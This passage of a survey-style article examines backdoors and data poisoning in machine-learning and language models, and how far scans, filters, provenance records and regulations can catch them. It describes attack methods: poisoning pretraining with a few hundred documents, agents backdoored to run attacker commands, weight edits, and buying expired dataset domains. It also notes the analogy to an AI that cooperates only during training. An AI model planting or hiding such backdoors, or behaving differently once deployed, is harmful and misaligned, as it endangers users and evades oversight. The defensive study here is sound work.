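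Real images have a finite but enormous number of possible values. Pichler and colleagues give a formula for how much training data a detector would need to be wrong no more than a quarter of the time against any attack. For images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey, where clean and poisoned data may overlap by up to 1%, it would need more than 10^940 images. Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can still work in specific cases. MM-BD, for example, assumes that the target class will have an unusually large margin.

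*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors that no efficient algorithm can find, even with full access to the model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for some deep networks, even unlimited computation barely helps to tell a tampered model from an honestly trained one. This result requires a fixed random first layer, whole-number inputs, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much.

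### A game between attacker and defender

Because of the 2022 theorem, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied input checks instead of model scans. They describe the problem as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses the kind of inputs that will occur and an original function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs, x*, as the trigger.
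3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, and must say which. The defender can read the whole function and run it on other inputs.

The random trigger makes defence possible. If the attacker could pick f after seeing the trigger, they could start with a function that already treats x* as an exception and make f* by removing the exception. The defender could not then tell which function was the original.

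With unlimited computation, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class, written d. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Functions that answer yes above some cut-off on a line have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off gives yes to a smaller number and no to a larger one. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is

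max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(dε) )

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and may have to guess if it isn't.

The defender can win by retraining, which means labeling a random sample of inputs with the suspect function's answers and learning a new function from them. The sample must be large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably contains no altered inputs. The new function then predicts what the original function would have answered on the input being tested. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority answer differs from the suspect function's, the input is probably the trigger.

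If d is 1,000 and the attacker may change one input in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs. Each sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an altered input. With enough votes, the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time. If the attacker may instead change one input in a thousand, the proof gives no useful guarantee.

### Efficient defence and its limits

The learning method in that proof can take exponential time. But some classes are efficiently learnable, meaning that an algorithm can learn any function in the class from random examples in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The defender can retrain with that algorithm, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable if ε is small enough.

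Defence can also be easier than learning. In a decision tree, for example, each series of questions ends at a leaf that gives the answer. If the tree has 1,000 leaves, those that are 20 or more questions deep together receive fewer than one in 1,000 uniformly random inputs. If a backdoor changes the tree's answer on at most one input in a trillion, its trigger will almost always reach such a leaf. The defender only has to run the tree once on an input and check the depth of the leaf it reaches.

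Efficient defence fails for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. This class includes obfuscated programs, whose code is scrambled so that reading it gives no useful help in finding the altered input. Christiano and colleagues proved that, under cryptographic assumptions that make such scrambling possible, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every attacker. They leave open whether efficient defence is possible for shallow circuits, in which signals pass through only a few layers of gates.

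They study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates during training but not afterwards. The analogy is imperfect because, in the AI system's case, no attacker has to make the bad behaviour work for a random trigger. They are also wary of defences that retrain the model, since a similar learning process would have produced the problem. They hope for more defences like the one for decision trees, which examines how a function reaches its answer.

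In some tasks, a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this using the structure of the correct answers. If they follow a linear function with f(0) = 0, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The defender can choose r at random, query the model on x + r and r, and subtract the second answer from the first. Because r is random, neither query is likely to contain the trigger. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to linear, polynomial or certain other simple functions, but recognising road signs has no known structure of this kind.

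### Worst cases and ordinary poisoning

The impossibility results show that no scan can certify every model from an untrusted supplier as free of backdoors. Only experiments such as the TrojAI tests can measure how often an attacker who simply adds mislabelled examples to a training set leaves detectable signs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because earlier researchers had found statistical traces of it. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the obfuscated functions in their proof.

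*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples of the same kind can learn the rule too. The defender can run the same training procedure that taught the model the rule. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant this way. The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the randomness in training, or tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key.

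Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggered examples of an easy rule, the attacker's backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. With a hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

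This result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that a model has a backdoor. The defender also needs examples of triggered inputs, which someone who has just downloaded a model doesn't have. Kaneko therefore used trigger inversion with a known target reply to propose likely triggers, then labelled them by running the backdoored model. When the trigger was one or two required phrases, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight phrases, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten phrases, most attempts failed even when the defender had 10,000 examples.

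## Poisoned public data: how little an audit has to find

A language model's developer can usually search the training data for poisoned documents before training starts. Much of this data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish, and the poisoned documents may be a few hundred among hundreds of millions.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies of poisoned web text assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model this is an enormous amount of text, so bigger models seemed safer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

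They studied pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a computing budget. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

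The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. To measure this, the team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

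The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total. The table shows how small a share of the training data this was.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 1 in 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 1 in 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 1 in 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 in 619,000 |

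The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra clean text did not weaken the effect, possibly because larger models learn more from each example.

Two further experiments gave similar results. The team continued the training of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished model, by training it further on a smaller dataset so that it would answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

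### Why a fixed count makes the audit harder

Suppose an auditor reads a random sample of documents and always recognises a poisoned one. If 0.1% of the documents in the dataset are poisoned, a sample of 3,000 gives the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one, however large the dataset is.

If the attacker plants 250 documents regardless of the dataset's size, the auditor has to read a fixed share of the whole dataset instead. For a share s, the chance of finding at least one poisoned document is about

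1 − (1 − s)^250

which reaches 95% when s is 1.2%. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 million of them, and the auditor would have to read 3.1 million. At one document a minute, this would take one person about 26 working years. For a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the sample would grow to about 180 million documents.

An automatic filter can check every document, and it doesn't have to be perfect to stop a small attack. In this experiment, a filter that removed 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would probably have prevented the backdoor, because it would have left 100, which were too few. But the defender doesn't know how many documents an attacker has planted. If there are 2,500, a filter that catches 90% will leave about 250, and 2,500 documents would be only 0.0016% of the largest model's data.

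False alarms matter less here than in an input check, because a developer can discard the flagged text. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of 260 million documents, the developer loses 2.6 million documents but may not need them. But a person reviewing the flagged documents would find only about one poisoned document in every 10,000, even if the filter had caught all 250.

### Whether the backdoor survives later training

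After pretraining a language model, developers train it further to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools before they release it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive this further training. When they continued to train the Pythia models on clean text, the attack success rate slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They also did not test models above 13 billion parameters, or pretraining backdoors that did anything more complicated than make the model produce gibberish or switch languages.

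Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data to train them as agents that carry out tasks by writing computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent write a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program.

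They tested two triggers: a string of symbols that never occurs in ordinary text, and a type of file path that could appear on a company's own computers. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

| Parameters | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
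| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single try. If every prompt had the same chance p of success per attempt, 92.7% would require

1 − (1 − p)^32 = 0.927

so p would be about 8%. Hu and colleagues argue that 32 attempts is the right measure because many users may run an agent many times, and one success is enough to compromise a machine.

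Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

This attack needed far more poison than the gibberish backdoor. A rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250-document result. With the rare string and only 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts. With 50,000 documents the figure was 0.8%, which suggests chance has a large effect at these levels. The team trained only one model at each of the lower rates. The 250-document result therefore doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to take over a finished agent.

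### What filters, deduplication and outlier tests can find

Developers already filter web text to remove spam and low-quality pages. A filter that measures how natural text looks would probably have caught the documents in the 250-document experiment, since each ended in several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into the training data and left filtering to future work. They therefore measured how few poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor, but not how many would get past a developer's checks.

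Fluent text is harder to filter. The most effective documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment read like ordinary technical writing, and the file-path trigger added no unusual string. The team argues that a filter would need to catch nearly all of the poison, but did not measure how much any filter catches. Their tests with fewer poisoned documents give some idea of what a partial filter might achieve. Removing 99.5% of the 500,000 documents would leave 2,500. In the training run the team used to compare doses, the same reduction lowered attack success with the rare string from 20.0% to 1.4%.

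Deduplication removes documents that are identical or nearly identical to others in the dataset. It limits an attacker who posts one text on many websites, but it would probably have missed the poison in both experiments. Souly and colleagues began each document with a different ordinary passage and ended it with different random tokens, while Hu and colleagues varied the topics and writing styles.

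A developer could also search for an unusual string that recurs in otherwise unrelated documents. Microsoft's scanner does something similar with the text that a model leaks, but the trigger often appears in at least half of those outputs. In a full training set, usernames, product codes and error messages can also recur a few hundred times, so the trigger would be one of many candidates. A trigger that was an ordinary file path would stand out even less.

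Outlier tests usually run a model on each training item and look for items that it handles unusually. When the DTInspector team searched CIFAR-10 with STRIP, as described earlier, it found 64% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.13% of the clean ones. A text filter with the same rates would leave 90 of 250 poisoned documents and discard about 340,000 of 260 million clean ones. Removing that many poisoned documents would have been enough to stop the gibberish backdoor, but there is little reason to expect the same rates on web text. The poisoned share of the images was about 5,000 times larger than that of the documents. STRIP also works only once a model has learned the backdoor, so a developer would have to pay for a full training run before finding out which documents to remove.

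### False medical text without a trigger

Poisoned text can do harm without a backdoor. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced small parts of a training set with medical misinformation. They used no trigger, so the false claims could affect the answer to any question on the subject.

Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens was enough to make a model more likely to repeat medical errors. In one test, 2,000 false articles about vaccines made up one million of 100 billion tokens, and the model's harmful output rose by 4.8%. The poisoned models still matched clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, which did not cover the false claims closely enough to reveal the fault. A tester could have found it by asking enough questions about vaccines, whereas finding a backdoor usually requires its trigger.

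Alber and colleagues' defence checks the model's answers, not its training data. It picks out the medical claims in an answer and compares them with a knowledge graph, a database of known relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall R, the share of harmful content that the check catches, with precision P, the share of its alarms that are correct:

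F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one alarm in five was false. The share of false alarms would be higher where harmful answers are rarer. The method also depends on a reliable database of the subject. No comparable database could show a company whether a passage of code or a file path belongs to a backdoor.

### Datasets that change after someone has checked them

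An audit also has to cover the same data that the developer later trains on. This is a problem for large image datasets that consist of web links and captions. LAION-5B, for example, lists about five billion images, which would take up several hundred terabytes. Maintainers of such datasets often can't publish the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so each user downloads them from the original websites.

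Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that a link can lead to a different image later. When the owner of a web address stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and replace every image there. The captions stay the same because they are part of the list.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up the addresses in ten datasets and checked which had expired and were for sale. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost $60. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their addresses had expired. The researchers knew of no real attack that had poisoned a dataset of this size.

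Their remedy is for the dataset's maintainer to publish a hash of every image with its link. The user's download program then discards any image that doesn't match. This catches every image replaced after the maintainer recorded it, but not one that was already poisoned by then.

The check also rejects harmless changes. A website may have resized or cropped an image, or saved it in another format, since the maintainer recorded it. The new file has a different hash even if the picture looks the same to a person. If websites had done this to a tenth of a dataset's images, the user would lose that tenth even without an attack. A more tolerant comparison would keep these images, but it would also accept some deliberate changes.

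After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended hash checks. The researchers also added support for these checks to the most popular program for downloading such datasets.

Hashes don't protect against vandalism in the copies of its text that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before the site copies an article can remain in the published copy. A matching hash would then confirm only that the user has the vandalised version. Carlini and colleagues recommend copying articles in a random order, or waiting to include new edits until moderators have had time to correct them. Souly and colleagues cite the Carlini group's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. This would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training set, or some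 1,700 times the 250 documents' share of the largest model's data.

### Poison that enters after pretraining

Many companies train a public model further or use a version someone else has adapted. In their November 2026 account of attacks on coding agents, Minnich and colleagues identify poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as two entry points at this stage. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds software packages and prompt templates. It also warns that one malicious entry in a shared collection of add-ons can spread to every agent that installs them automatically.

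A company that downloads a dataset for further training can inspect it, and these datasets are much smaller than a pretraining corpus. A downloaded checkpoint usually comes without its training data. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with Minnich and colleagues' account, studies an attacker who fine-tunes a coding model and publishes it with a harmless description. At the lower of two doses, the training set had about 600 poisoned recordings of coding tasks and 3,000 clean ones. An auditor who could recognise the poison would have a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned recording by reading 17 at random. The model's users could not do this check, because the attacker would publish only the weights.

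The backdoored models produced the attacker's command on up to 96.2% of triggered tasks. Users would have little reason to suspect them from their performance. One 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.6% on a test of command-line tasks, versus 31.0% for the clean version, and 40.9% on a test of software repairs, versus 42.9%. Further training on ordinary coding tasks did not remove the backdoor. Syros and colleagues also found that planting a reliable backdoor in a modern coding agent took more than a few poisoned examples, consistent with the high doses in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

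Some attacks edit a model's weights directly, leaving no poisoned data for an audit to find. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes planting false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, without reducing its performance on other medical tasks. The researchers tested this with 1,025 false facts. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. Advanced AI agents identified the unusual edits by examining the weights, so checking the model file can catch attacks that a data audit would miss.

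Scanning a model file for ordinary malware is not enough to rule out a backdoor. Some older model file formats can contain programs that run when a user opens the file. The newer SafeTensors format reduces this risk, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that it doesn't address harmful behaviour that the model has learned. A valid SafeTensors file can therefore still contain a backdoored model.

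Syros and colleagues recommend checking where a model came from and testing its behaviour in the software that will run it. They made a backdoor that worked in one coding program and stayed inactive in another, so a company that tested the model in a different program from the one it will use could miss the backdoor even if the trigger appeared during testing.

Like Hu and colleagues, they also recommend limiting what an agent can do. A company can give the agent only the permissions it needs, require a person to approve risky commands, and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful command can do little damage. These measures don't depend on finding the poisoned data or knowing the trigger, because they restrict the harmful action itself. They offer less protection when the backdoor makes the agent write subtly insecure code, which a programmer may approve and later run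 outside the sandbox.

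## Records of origin: what a provenance audit can establish

A provenance audit examines a model's history instead of its behaviour, so the auditor doesn't need to guess the trigger or the target. But the audit depends on somebody having kept records at the time. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications on the data behind language models, that a trained model's weights don't link back to the documents it learned from. They distinguish provenance, which is where data came from, from lineage, which is how it changed afterwards, and an audit covers both.

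### The five steps of an audit

1. List every dataset, base model and adapter that went into the model. The base model is the one the developer started from, and an adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how it behaves.
2. Trace each item to its source, and that source to its own sources.
3. Recompute the hash of each file and compare it with the publisher's, then check any signature.
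4. Record every later change to the files and who made it.
5. Flag anything the records don't explain.

Suppose a company has trained a public language model to answer its customers' questions, using 38,000 of its own support conversations and 12,000 from a public dataset. The company's list of components leaves out an adapter for French, which the auditor finds in the program that starts the model.

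In the second step, the auditor traces the base model to its developer's website and the public dataset to a volunteer project. The adapter came from an account on a model-sharing site that gives no information about its training data.

The third step catches a swapped file because the base model's hash doesn't match the one its developer signed. An employee had downloaded the model from an unofficial copy of the website, where somebody had replaced it with a backdoored version. The auditor can detect the swap without knowing the trigger, or even that the new file has a backdoor.

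The public dataset passes the same check, although 200 of its conversations are poisoned. A volunteer added them before the project signed and published the dataset, so the hash and the signature are both correct.

In the fourth step, the auditor reads in the company's log that an employee removed 2,000 duplicates from 40,000 conversations. The file has 38,000, as it should. If it had 38,300, the auditor would ask where the other 300 came from. The volunteer project published only its final file, so the auditor can't see who contributed which conversations.

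The auditor therefore flags the adapter and the public dataset. The company now knows where to look more closely, though neither flag is evidence of a backdoor. It could replace the adapter, read part of the dataset or scan the finished model, but if it does nothing, the poisoned conversations will stay in the training data.

### What each kind of record proves

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
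|---|---|---|
| Dataset or model card | How the creator describes the data or model | Whether the description is true and complete |
| Bill of materials | Which components the maker lists | Whether the maker left anything out |
| Hash | That a file matches the one the publisher hashed | Who the publisher is and whether the file was safe |
| Signature | That the holder of a particular key signed this exact file | Whether the signer was honest or had checked the contents |
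| Build attestation | Which files went into a process and which came out | Whether the input files were harmless |

A dataset card or model card is a page of text describing the dataset's or model's origin, purpose and known limits. Creators write them by hand, and Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, point out that nothing guarantees they are accurate or complete. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite an earlier analysis of Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, in which only 44.2% of models had cards.

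A bill of materials is a parts list, an idea that software developers borrowed from manufacturing. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes two widely used formats for software: SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both now have fields for AI models and datasets, because the original formats didn't cover everything that matters in an AI system. Software can read these lists, so a company with hundreds of models can quickly find every model whose list includes a particular dataset. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes a move towards lists that software can also verify.

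In January 2026, Vandendriessche and colleagues described adoption of AI bills of materials as limited. They cite a survey in which only about half of respondents were familiar with ordinary software bills of materials. Developers have to update the lists whenever a component changes, and the two formats are not always compatible. *AIGen* (2026) reduces the work by extracting details from the tools that developers use to manage training and having a language model help write the list. Someone should still check the generated text, since a wrong entry could send an auditor to the wrong source.

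To sign a model, the publisher computes its hash and combines it with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher has. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the signature no longer matches. According to *Sentry* (2025), this lets users verify that nobody tampered with a file on its way to them. A hash without a signature offers less protection, because someone who can replace a file on a website may also be able to replace the hash posted beside it.

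*Sentry* describes Sigstore, a framework for signing software. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a model-signing tool that can use Sigstore. A large model usually consists of many files, so the tool hashes each one and signs the list of hashes.

### Recording the training run

A signature on a finished model doesn't show how the publisher made it. A build attestation is a signed record of a process, such as a training run, that links the files that went in to the files that came out. Vandendriessche and colleagues built a training platform that produces one for every model:

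1. A developer submits a dataset, a starting model and the training settings.
2. The platform trains the model on its own machines, where the developer can't run other code.
3. It hashes the inputs and outputs and signs a record that links them.
4. It adds a signed bill of materials in CycloneDX format.

A customer can later check whether the model they received is the one the platform trained, and whether a given dataset is the one the platform used. Producing the bill of materials took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

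The main drawback is inflexibility. The prototype accepts only a few approved training procedures for tables and images, because a developer who could run any code on the platform could falsify the record. It can't train a language model. Other systems rely on secure hardware to protect the record, but Vandendriessche and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in such hardware.

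The platform reliably detected changes to files after training. But Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned data in a valid format "will evade detection", because the platform doesn't check the quality or purpose of the data. If Gu and colleagues had trained their stop-sign model on the platform, it would have accurately recorded which images they used and signed the result.

The attestation also depends on the platform's signing key staying secret, since anyone who stole it could forge records. Each attestation covers only one training run, so if a developer starts from somebody else's model, the record contains that model's hash but not the data it was trained on. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave it to future work to link records automatically into a full history.

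### How accurate the existing records are

An audit is limited by the records that dataset creators have left. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, examined 44 popular collections of text for fine-tuning language models, which contained 1,858 datasets. Working with legal experts, they looked for the licence that each dataset's creators had chosen and classified its permitted use as commercial, non-commercial, academic only, or unspecified. They compared their results with the listings on three websites.

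A licence is one of the simplest facts to record about a dataset, so licence errors suggest that other recorded details are unreliable too, although the licence itself is unrelated to whether the data is poisoned. The table gives percentages, and the last row is calculated from the researchers' counts.

| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets listed without a licence | 72 | 69 | 70 |
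| Listings that agree with the audit | 43 | 35 | 54 |
| Listings more permissive than the audit found | 29 | 27 | 16 |
| Stated licences that the audit confirmed | 67 | 46 | 86 |

The second row includes datasets that had no licence listed on the website and for which the researchers found none. The third includes datasets that a website listed without a licence although their creators had restricted their use. Of the licences stated on Hugging Face, more than half had a wrong or unsupported category. The researchers suspect that contributors often took the licence for a project's code to be the licence for its data.

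The researchers' search reduced the share of datasets without a licence to about 31%. Some creators may never have chosen a licence, in which case an audit has no record to find.

Tracing the text itself was harder. Developers combine datasets into collections, and those into larger ones, and often lose track of the original sources. Volunteers had to read about 500 academic papers to recover them. About 7% of the datasets contained text from web pages that the creators had not identified.

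These figures are from 2023 and cover only fine-tuning data. Creators were already stating licences more often by then. Only 12% of datasets released in 2023 had none, compared with roughly 50% to 80% in the years before 2022.

Outsiders often have no records of pretraining data to check. Hohensinner and colleagues report that the major developers keep their sources secret for commercial reasons. Training on text that another model wrote adds a gap, because the developer may not know what that model was trained on.

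Some tools try to fill these gaps by searching for sources after a model answers. Hohensinner and colleagues caution that the documents found this way support the answer but aren't necessarily ones the model learned from. Their survey leaves out data security, so it doesn't assess how well provenance methods find poisoned data.

### What security agencies recommend

The most detailed official advice on these records is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with two other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read the guidance.

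The agencies recommend keeping a signed log of data changes that people can add to but not rewrite. The supplier of a dataset should sign the original version, and anyone who changes it should sign the new one. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stop the run and look for changes. These measures would help catch someone who replaced a file inside the company.

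The agencies suggest asking outside suppliers of data and models to certify that their training data contains no known compromised data. Such a certification covers only compromised data that the supplier knows about. In the invented example, the volunteer project could truthfully certify its dataset because it has not discovered the 200 poisoned conversations.

Data collected directly from the web has no earlier version to compare it with. The agencies suggest accepting an item, such as an image and its caption, only if it appears on many different websites. They advise organisations that can't check web data properly to avoid it until better safeguards exist. They also call filtering such data "a best-effort endeavor" and don't prescribe a method.

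Some of the agencies' advice doesn't suit backdoors. They suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that using more than 20 times as much clean text did not weaken their backdoor. The agencies also say that a sudden change in a model's performance is more likely to indicate an attack than a gradual one, but a backdoored model performs normally until the trigger appears.

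Australia led a second guide, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, and agencies from seven other countries, including New Zealand, co-signed it. It recommends that organisations require AI bills of materials or equivalent records and keep a register of the model versions they have tested and approved. It also warns that hashes and signatures only verify that a file matches its source, so they can't reveal changes made before publication.

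Both guides are advice, and neither creates a legal duty.

### The EU's public summary of training data

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. The notice set August 2026 as the start of enforcement, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

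The European Commission describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". For text, a developer has to:

- choose one of three sizes for the training data: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion;
- name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the text from all public datasets used;
- list the top 10% of the internet domains it collected data from, ranked by the amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer);
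- describe other sources, such as user data and text written by AI models, in general terms.

The summary doesn't have to list individual documents or the exact mix of sources. The AI Office, which supervises the rule, can check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether the developer used a specific piece of content.

This isn't detailed enough to expose poisoning. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens from public datasets, it would have to name only those with more than 300 billion. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment had about 420,000 tokens in total, so a dataset could be 700,000 times larger than that and still go unnamed. Listing a website doesn't show which of its pages the developer used, or what they contained at the time. The rule is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, which doesn't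 require a search for poisoned data.

If researchers found poisoned data in a large public dataset, the summaries could help by showing which developers had listed that dataset.

Blankvoort and colleagues found only four summaries published by January 2026, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Enforcement had not yet begun, so these figures don't show how well developers comply now.

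Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents on a checklist of 242 items. Transparency scores ranged from 33% for Phi-4 to 93% for Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public initiative. A high score means the developer filled in the template clearly and fully, not that the data is safe.

One of the four summaries describes Bielik, a Polish language model, as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model. Under the template, developers who modify a model should report only the data they added and link to the original model's summary if there is one. Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from Mistral, so anyone using these summaries to trace Bielik's training data could not have gone back further than the data added in fine-tuning.

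### A valid signature on a poisoned file

The main criticism of provenance audits is that they establish who supplied a file, not whether it is harmless. In the invented example, the volunteer project's signature is genuine even though the data is poisoned. The problem is greatest when the supplier is the attacker. In the scenario that Syros and colleagues studied, the attacker fine-tunes a backdoored coding model and publishes it under their own name. Such an attacker can sign the model like any other publisher.

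Supporters of these records can reply that the records narrow the search. Suppose the company in the example has people read random conversations, and these readers always recognise a poisoned one. If they sample from all 50,000, they have to read about 750 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 200 poisoned conversations. The records show that the company's own conversations are fully logged, while outsiders contributed to the public dataset. If the readers start with the public dataset, they only have to read about 180. If the company had 1.2 million conversations of its own, starting there would reduce the number from about 18,000 to 180.

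Records also make a recall possible. If the volunteer project discovers the poison six months later, the company can search its bills of materials for the dataset's hash and find every model trained on it. Without these lists, it would have to rely on each team to remember what it had used.

Repairing those models is harder than finding them. The company can't subtract a dataset from a model's weights, and both Gu and colleagues and Syros and colleagues found that further training on clean data may leave the backdoor in place. The safest course is to return to a version of the model that predates the dataset and retrain without it. This works only if the company has kept that version and can confirm from its hash that nobody has changed it.

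It is unclear how many backdoors such audits would catch. Vandendriessche and colleagues tested whether their platform detects altered files, and Mahari and colleagues measured errors in licence records. Neither team measured the share of backdoored models that an audit catches, and the two official guides give no figure.

A rough estimate for hash and signature checks alone would be

share caught = a × r

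where a is the share of backdoors that enter after the publisher has signed the file, and r is the share of those cases in which somebody checks the signature. This assumes that the checks catch every swapped file and no data that was bad from the start. If 40% of backdoors entered after signing and users checked half of the affected files, the audits would catch 20%. Better tools and stricter rules can raise r, but a depends on where attackers choose to act. If most of them poison data before anyone signs it, even universal signature checks would miss most backdoors.

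## Tests that link a model to its training data

A provenance audit relies on records, which a dishonest supplier can falsify. Several research teams have built tests that directly compare a model with its training data. Such a test can show whether a model was produced from the data its developer declared, whether it trained on a particular dataset, or whether known data can explain one of its outputs.

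### Did the model come from the declared data?

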